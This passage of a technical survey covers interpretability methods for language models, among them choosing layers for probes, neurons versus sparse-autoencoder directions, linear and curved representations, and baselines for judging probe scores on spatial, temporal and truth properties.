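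Untrained models had no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, which suggests that models learn this behaviour. In most of the tests, the team changed activations after layer 1. In one Qwen2 model they also tried layer 7, where the jump was smoother but still there.

These experiments measure the output, so they don't show at which layer the model settles on one interpretation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by blending the embeddings of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply between the two. A probe in the early layers could therefore report a mixture that the later layers no longer contain.

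There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to resist small changes to their activations. A model may store more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress this noise without suppressing the features, which is a form of error correction. It should therefore react more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two features.

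Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They obtained directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and various languages by subtracting average activations for contrasting prompts. Then they rotated activations at an early layer towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the activation near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. Let x and y be the pushes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push that would be enough on its own. The results fit the curve

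x^p + y^p = 1

If p is 2, this is a circle. An even mixture then needs x = y = 0.71, and its total length is √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1, the same as for a single direction. With a larger p, mixtures need a stronger push. For 318 pairs of concept directions in Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. Concept directions gave values above 2 in all six models in the study.

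The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture needs x = y = 0.74 and a total length of 1.05, about 5% more than a single direction needs. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers tilted the directions away from the true ones. Directions from contrasting prompts are only approximate, so the figure for real models may be too low. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the flat regions may reflect some general robustness rather than error correction. A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, since their early searches for the directions with the highest p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

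The main consequence for experiments is that weak interventions can give misleading results. If a slight change to a pattern has no effect, the activation may have stayed within its stable region.

### How far separately trained copies agree

Developers could train the same model twice from different random starting values. If a mid-layer pattern appeared in only one of the two copies, we would learn little from it about models in general.

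In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small models with up to 12 layers and 124 million parameters. For each attention head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, scoring a perfect match as 1. In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the early and late layers were easier to match than those in the middle. Training with a different algorithm that keeps the weights smaller improved the match in deeper models and barely changed their performance.

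The residual stream agreed much better across copies than the heads did. Bali and colleagues used CKA for the stream and a different measure for the heads, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. But the copies seem to arrange texts similarly while using different heads. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that texts have similar neighbours at the peaks of unrelated models.

But CKA ignores rotations, so two copies could place every text at the same distance from every other text and still use different directions for basketball. A finding such as "the sport is readable at the end of the name by layer 6" may carry over to another copy, but researchers have to look again for the direction itself and the attention head that reads it. Nobody has repeated this comparison on copies of a large current model, which is very expensive to train twice.

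### Where "middle" fails as a rule

The best depth differs between model families even when the method is the same. In the study by Odonnat and colleagues, it was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Intrinsic dimension peaked late in OPT, and in OLMo it had a second peak near the end that was as high as the first.

The best layer to examine also depends on the property. Sentence length is easiest to read in the early layers. The words in the input become harder to identify through the first half of the layers and then somewhat easier again, probably because the model is preparing to produce words. A probe for the next token should do best at the very end. Even methods without a fixed target work only in some layers. For example, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

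The best layer also depends on how the researcher reads the activations. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets in *Reading Between the Layers*. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of cases when they averaged the activations over all tokens, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used a special summary token. For models trained specifically to compare sentences, the final layer was best when they read the summary token or last token, but an early layer was best when they averaged. Most of the 25 models were small and read text in both directions, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. The best layer in chatbots probably still depends on the reading method, because an average includes tokens that have received no information from the rest of the sentence.

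Batra and colleagues built an index that uses only geometric measures, such as intrinsic dimension, to find the best layer without training any probes. Its choices gained 1.2 percentage points over the last layer, compared with 3.0 for the best possible choice, and were among the three best layers about half the time. The index is useful when there are no labelled examples. But anyone testing whether a pattern represents a particular property needs labelled examples anyway, and can use them to scan all the layers.

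### A procedure for choosing layers

A scan along the following lines avoids most of these problems:

1. Divide the examples into three sets, for training, selection and testing. Keep everything about one athlete, city or grid in the same set, so that a probe can't succeed by remembering it.
2. Record activations at every layer and at several token positions. For a fact about a person, include the last token of the name and the position where the model gives its answer. In a long conversation, include early and late positions, since a direction can drift.
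3. At each layer, record the residual stream and also the attention output, the MLP output and the rescaled vector that enters the MLP block.
4. Train the same kind of probe at every location on the training set, and compare the probes on the selection set.
5. Fix one location, write it on the claim sheet, and only then score its probe on the test set.
6. Report the scores for all layers, and how many locations the scan covered.

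Without a separate selection set for choosing the location, the best test score overstates how well a probe works. Suppose a property has two equally common values and no layer contains any information about it. With 100 test examples, each probe scores 50% on average, give or take about 5 points. If a model has 36 layers and the probes' errors are independent, the best of the 36 will score about 61%. If the scan covers 5 positions and 8 vectors per layer, there are 1,440 locations, and the best will score about 67%. That score would look like a clear signal if reported alone, but the same probe would score about 50% on fresh examples.

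Real scans inflate results less than this, because neighbouring layers contain similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it, as the typical error is still about 1.6 points with 1,000 examples. Odonnat and colleagues tried around 250 locations for each model and task and say they picked the best ones by test accuracy, so those gains are upper limits. Averaging over 24 tasks keeps the inflation down. Their fixed choice of 60% depth needs the same caution, because they based it on the best depths in the same nine models they then evaluated it on.

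The scores from every layer are more informative than the best score alone. In the Jordan case, the curve at the last name token levels off early. If the highest score were at layer 15, reporting only that layer would suggest that the sport is first represented halfway through the model, when it was already represented several layers earlier. The curve at the word "of" would be different, because information about the sport reaches that position in a later layer.

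The best layer for reading a pattern may be the wrong one for changing it. The activation at "Jordan" can remain easy to read after layer 16, but by then the main attention head that copies the sport to the end of the prompt has already run, so changing the activation would have little effect on the answer. For an intervention, it is better to start at the layer where the curve first levels off and try several layers from there.

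## Choosing the kind of pattern to look for: neurons, directions or curved surfaces

The claim sheet for the fruit grids includes the assumption that a two-dimensional subspace contains each fruit's position. The model could instead encode the position in a few single neurons, along a curve, or as a vector for the fruit combined with a vector for its place. The choice of pattern determines what a probe measures and what an intervention changes, so a test for the wrong pattern can fail even though the model represents the property.

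### Single neurons and unrelated inputs

A neuron in a transformer is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It produces a single number for each token, and the block adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Neurons are convenient because we can list them all without training anything to find them. The network trained on Amazon reviews, for example, had a single unit whose value gave the reviewer's sentiment.

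Most neurons looked harder to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early results on language models were discouraging too. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

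Neurons that respond to unrelated things are polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are others. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two concepts along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so the layer can represent both concepts without superposition, yet each neuron responds to both.

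### Three concepts in two dimensions

With superposition, there are more concepts than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose an activation of only two numbers has to store three sports, and the model places them 120 degrees apart:

- basketball: (1, 0)
- baseball: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only baseball is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and its dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A component that sets negative numbers to zero then outputs 1 for baseball and 0 for the other two, with no error.

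If basketball and baseball are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The component still detects the right sports, but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few of the stored concepts occur together. Thousands of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the errors much smaller than in this example.

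Neither number means much by itself, since the first is positive for basketball and negative for the other two sports. The overlap also makes the model's weights harder to interpret. A component that writes "basketball" and one that reads "baseball" have a connection of −0.5 here, although they are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components can have a large interference weight between them even if they are never active on the same text.

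### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A researcher who suspects superposition needs to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to do this. It converts an activation x into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function such as setting negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to it, and the columns together form a dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

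‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that determines how much it counts.

In the example with three sports, the second term favours the right answer. If every dictionary direction has length 1, the autoencoder can rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from the baseball direction alone, at a total strength of 1. It could also use 0.5 along the negative first axis and 0.87 along the second, for a total strength of 1.37. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second term is smaller when the autoencoder uses the baseball direction.

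In practice, sparse autoencoders often find the wrong directions. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, because the common directions account for most of it. When all directions were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without having found the right directions.

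The same team then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B under three restrictions. Two fixed either the latents' directions or the weights that activate them at random values. The third kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to that start. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on a score for how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, 0.69 against 0.72 when single latents had to identify known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. A latent with a convincing label is therefore only weak evidence that the model has a concept in that direction.

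### The return to neurons

Neurons came back into favour in 2026, partly because dictionaries had disappointed researchers. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components with which Llama 3.1 8B could still choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They replaced every component outside the set with its average value. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. The sets they found using autoencoder latents were no smaller.

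Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse partly because they measured the output of the MLP block, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Sets chosen from that output had to be about 100 times larger. Inside the block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors computations that line up with individual neurons. The second matrix's output has no such preferred axes.

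Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look arbitrary seem to have started with one function and gained related ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak a response still counts and on what counts as one function.

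Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the values in these groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, from which a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from, say, passages about Colorado. In a harder test, the judge model had to simulate a neuron's strong values token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

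*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two prompts that otherwise have little in common, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This answers the old objection to neurons fairly well, though layer 28 of 32 is late enough that "John" may just be part of the next-word prediction.

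Other results suggest that neurons are less simple than this. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons closely associated with one concept respond to several, although mostly at different strengths. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test of weak values on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, newly invented patterns or attempts to get around a model's safety training.

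Individual neurons are probably easier to interpret than most researchers thought in 2023, but a given property doesn't necessarily have its own neuron. Even grammatical number, which has only two values, took about 200 neurons. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact.

Neurons may be the right unit in some parts of a model and directions in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Each neuron writes one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it also has a direction there. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*,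 found that adding these vectors steers models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons are therefore a sensible place to start for claims about how an MLP block computes something, while a direction or subspace is the more natural choice for claims about what the residual stream contains at some position.

### When one direction works in every context

The linear representation hypothesis generalises the picture of sports as directions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state it as

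h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation and each c is the vector of one concept that is present. A common addition is that a longer vector means a stronger concept, or more confidence that it is present. The strong form of the hypothesis applies this to every concept, and the weak form only to some.

If the hypothesis is true of a concept, its direction should be the same in every context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how closely a small network approaches this. Its data have two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles gives one shape direction, and blue shapes give another. Let α be the cosine similarity of the two, so that 1 means a single direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For a linear network with one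 hidden layer, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how much the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they depend on shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the target outputs. α is 0.6 if both are 0.25, and 1 if either is 0. For a network trained to output shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0, so the network learns one shape direction for both colours, even from inputs that mix the two properties.

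The value of α matters for probes. Yang and colleagues show that a probe trained on red shapes and tested on blue ones has an error rate of about

Φ(−αd)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is half the distance between blue squares and blue circles, divided by their spread along the probe's direction. With d = 2, the error is 2.3% for α = 1, 11.5% for α = 0.6, and 50% for α = 0. The truth probes that failed on negated sentences may be an example of low α.

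The exact solution assumes symmetric data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues extended it and found that more layers bring the directions closer together in linear networks. Nonlinear functions push them apart, so the vectors just before a nonlinear step are better aligned than the ones just after it. They found signs of this in Google's Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities made probes transfer better. Measuring how similar a concept's directions are across contexts is therefore more useful than asking whether the concept is linear.

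*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the hypothesis more directly. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, one of them negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths. Changing the strength therefore changed which behaviour appeared, not just how intense it was. In a second experiment, each of two vectors steered the model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task instead of combining the two.

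Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation, so a model may never produce anything like them on ordinary text. Hewitt responds that average differences between activations are no more natural and usually steer worse. That is a fair point about steering, but the experiments don't show that ordinary activations behave this way. They do show that a result at one strength may not hold at another, so anyone testing a direction should try several strengths and check for unrelated effects.

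### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties have a shape that a single direction can't reproduce. Monday is as close to Sunday as to Tuesday, but on a straight line that starts with Monday and ends with Sunday, these two are the furthest apart. On a circle, all neighbours can be equally close. Placing seven days around a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0) gives these first coordinates:

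| Day | First coordinate |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A readout along this direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Another direction could separate all seven days, but not in calendar order. Two directions together give each day's position on the circle, and counting forward a fixed number of days is a rotation.

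Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, examined the loop formed by the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. This loop was already known and probably comes from the statistics of the training text. The team asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Months also formed a loop, while letters and ages lay on open curves.

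Then they replaced the model's activation with points between one day and another. Between Tuesday and Friday, points along the curve made the model favour Wednesday and then Thursday. Points on the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated word more likely than any day. This may be because the straight line cuts through the inside of the circle above. Halfway from Tuesday to Friday, it passes only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is close and the model's activations rarely or never fall.

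Distances between activations along the curve also better matched how different the model's output probabilities were for each pair of answers.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would move the output smoothly from one answer to the next, and the activations they found followed the curve. This is good evidence that the curve affects the output. But the main experiments used layer 28 of 32 and grouped activations by the correct answer, so they are better evidence of how the model prepares an answer than of how its middle layers store the day in the question.

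A linear probe can identify the day of the week without revealing that the days form a circle, because each day lies further along some direction than the other six. Plotting the average activation for each day, or editing an activation in small steps, is more informative. If the model's output makes sense at both ends of the edit but not in between, the path has probably left the surface on which the model's activations lie.

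### Who did what to whom

A plain sum of concepts also loses word order. "The linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word gives the same result for both. To tell them apart, a model has to store which noun is the subject and which is the object.

One solution is a tensor product, which combines a vector for the content, the filler, with a vector for its position in the structure, the role. To combine them, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role and arrange the products in a table. The whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

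f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let "linguist" be (1, 2) and "chef" be (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. If the linguist is the subject, the rows of the summed table are (1, 3) and (2, 1). If the chef is the subject, they are (3, 1) and (1, 2). A plain sum of the two words would be (4, 3) in both cases. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) gives its first column, which is the subject's vector, (1, 2) in the first case and (3, 1) in the second. This step is linear, so an ordinary linear probe can do it. The model in the Jordan example does something similar by keeping first names and surnames in different parts of the space.

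Zhang and McCoy tested how well such tables fit real activations. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, they replaced the network's internal vector with one built from fillers and roles, and the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For language models, they used the activation at the full stop of simple sentences that drew on 77 occupations and five verbs. The tables accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these activations in Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 13B and gpt-oss-20b.

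This fit doesn't settle how language models combine words and roles, because an account that treated "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" as two unrelated concepts would fit the same sentences at least as well. That account would need 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 vectors, which is manageable here but becomes a problem with a full vocabulary and many roles, as Zhang and McCoy point out. A better test would fit the tables to sentences in which some occupations occur only as subjects, and then predict the activations when the same occupations are objects. Under either account, a probe for "chef" trained only on subjects may fail on objects, and an experimenter who wants to change the subject has to change the part of the activation that belongs to that role.

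### Split concepts and untrained models

Large dictionaries often divide one concept among several narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related failure called absorption, a general latent stays at zero whenever a more specific one covers the case. For example, a latent for athletes might be inactive for Michael Jordan because a latent for basketball players is active. Arora and colleagues count both among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries.

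Splitting can lead to a false negative. If a researcher removes one of ten latents for a concept and the output barely changes, it looks as though the model doesn't use the concept. A curved pattern can cause the same problem. For example, a dictionary could give each weekday its own latent, and none of them would contain the order of the days. Researchers can check for this by comparing the best single latent or neuron with a probe that uses many at once. If the probe does much better, the property is probably spread out, and the claim should be about a subspace or a curve.

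The opposite mistake is to find structure that didn't come from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge which tokens activated that latent. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were further apart in small models.

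In a network with random weights, the same token still starts with the same vector each time, so a latent can respond reliably to one word and get an accurate description. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses, like autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

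Researchers can usefully compare trained and random models by how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained Pythia models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A researcher who finds a latent for basketball can therefore check whether it also activates on "Michael Jordan" and "slam dunk", which don't contain the word, and whether an autoencoder trained on a random copy of the model finds a latent that does the same.

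## Decoding a property of the world, and judging the score

Suppose someone claims that a model represents where places are, with one direction for latitude and another for longitude. To test this, researchers usually train a linear probe, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Judging the probe's score is harder than fitting the probe, because the name of a place already contains some information about its location before any layer has run.

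### Fitting a linear probe

The best-known probes of this kind come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They used Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six lists of names. Three lists contained places (worldwide, in the United States and in New York City). The other three contained historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines, each with a date. The procedure was the same for every list:

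1. Run each name through the model, alone or after a short prompt, and save the activation at its last token after every layer.
2. For one layer, put the activations in a matrix A with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates in a matrix Y.
3. Fit the probe's weights W on a training set of names.
4. Use W to predict the coordinates or dates of names outside the training set.

The third step uses ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

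‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate, as for the smallest Llama-2, could fit many chance patterns in the training names. The best weights are W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. If each activation were a single number a, the formula would reduce to Σay / (Σa² + λ). With Σay = 12 and Σa² = 4, the weight is 3 for λ = 0 and 2 for λ = 2. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They predicted each training name's coordinates with a probe fitted to all the other names, and kept the λ with the smallest error.

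The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. If three places have latitudes of 20, 40 and 60 and the probe predicts 30, 40 and 50, R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score.

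The probes reached 0.88 for places worldwide with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 with the 70-billion one, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model", and took the largest model's better score on New York as a hint that larger models may form maps of single cities.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Whether 0.88 is impressive depends on how far someone could get without the model. One of the names in the data is "Iowa's Dallas County", from which a simple program could learn roughly where to put it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. Let T be the property to predict, O a simple description of the input, and I the full input. Then

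floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once we know O, and E averages it over all inputs. The floor is therefore the best possible R² from the simple description, and the ceiling is the best possible R² from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

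U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe does no better than the simple description and 1 if it gets everything the input allows.

For places and dates, Garg's simple description was a count of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. Garg trained three standard predictors on these counts, using the original training names, and used the one that did best on a validation set as the floor, which therefore requires no language model. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate how well a perfectly informed reader could infer a location or date from these names.

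For places worldwide, the floor was 0.61. The smaller model scored 0.88, so U is 0.27 / 0.39, or about 0.7. Spelling accounts for much of the raw score, but the probe recovers most of what spelling doesn't explain.

| Names | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
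| Places, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

New York City is the clearest failure. Its floor is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37, so the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling and the larger model's does about equally well. Many of these names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model may make better use of such cues. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their New York probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training. The same score can also mean different things. The 7-billion-parameter model gets 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but U is 0.46 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

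These values of U are approximate. A name like "Springfield" doesn't determine a location, so the true ceiling is below 1, and using it would raise any positive U. A better predictor could infer location more accurately from the spelling, which would raise the floor and lower U.

A score below the floor also doesn't prove that the activations contain only spelling. By the last token, the model may have discarded some of the letters and added other information. A fairer test for New York would be to train one probe on the activations and letter counts together, and compare its score with that of a probe trained on the letter counts alone. Garg proves that normalising the gain from adding the activations never gives a lower result than U, at least with unlimited data.

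The ceiling matters most when a score drops, because the data may have become less informative while the model's representation is still as good. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies of a single effect, as statisticians do in a meta-analysis. The model was given each study's sampling variance but had to infer from the results how much the true effects differed between studies. Garg then used a probe to read the total weight that the studies deserve, which depends on both quantities. When Garg switched to data with relatively more sampling noise, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the model recovered about the same share of the information available, although the new data contained less information about the between-study differences.

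Headroom can disappear in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling if the property stops depending on what the model has to infer, and the ceiling falls to the floor if the input stops revealing what the model has to infer. In both cases, a probe can't provide evidence about the inference, however well the model performs it.

### Truth and user attributes

Garg applied the same check to other published probes, including probes for the Othello board and for whether a statement is true. The published truth scores came from Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a direction in Llama-2 separates true statements from false ones. The floor for truth uses sequences of words and characters in the statement. It is near chance on most of the datasets, but it reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, because the wording alone predicts the answer. For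 example, a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is probably true.

A harder test is to train on one kind of statement and test on another. The scores below are accuracies, so chance is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Locations of cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
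| Locations of cities, plain only | Negated locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect something other than wording, because wording that predicts truth for numbers doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. In the last row, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model gets nearly all the "smaller than" statements wrong. It had probably found a direction for something like "the first number is larger", and using that to predict truth gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. This shortcut doesn't work if the training data includes both kinds of statement.

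The second row also contrasts with the result of Herrmann and Levinstein, whose truth probes failed on negated sentences even after training on other negated sentences. The two tests used different statements and different kinds of probe, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

The probes for user attributes fare worse. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chat model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's floor, computed from the words of the conversation, is 0.92 to 0.98. For age it is 0.98, which leaves a headroom of only 0.02. The floor is high because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the text makes that attribute obvious. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents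 its user. A better test would use conversations in which the attribute is hard to guess from the words. The floor already falls to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it is trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's.

Headroom is smallest when the prompt states the property outright. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "The cup is above the table" and decoded the spatial relation from a Llama 3.2 model almost perfectly. A program that searched the prompt for the word "above" would presumably do as well. The team also ran a more informative test of how the relations fit together. They compared the vector for "diagonally above and right" with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The cosine similarity was 0.99 after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but only 0.39 in the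 full activation space.

### What static embeddings reproduce

Word associations, like letters, are a simple kind of feature. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which other words it occurs with. Places in the same region tend to be mentioned alongside the same names, languages and kinds of weather, so their vectors should be similar even if nothing computes a location.

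In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings in place of activations. To represent each name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, which have only 300 numbers each. The data covered 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the original split between training and test names. Depending on the embedding, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz's own probes on the smallest Llama-2 model reached 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published scores.

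Static embeddings therefore reach more than half of Llama-2's raw R², but Llama-2 is still clearly better. Garg's letter counts did slightly better than the static embeddings, scoring 0.61 for places and 0.60 for figures. Letter counts and embeddings probably don't carry exactly the same information, so a baseline that used both might score higher still.

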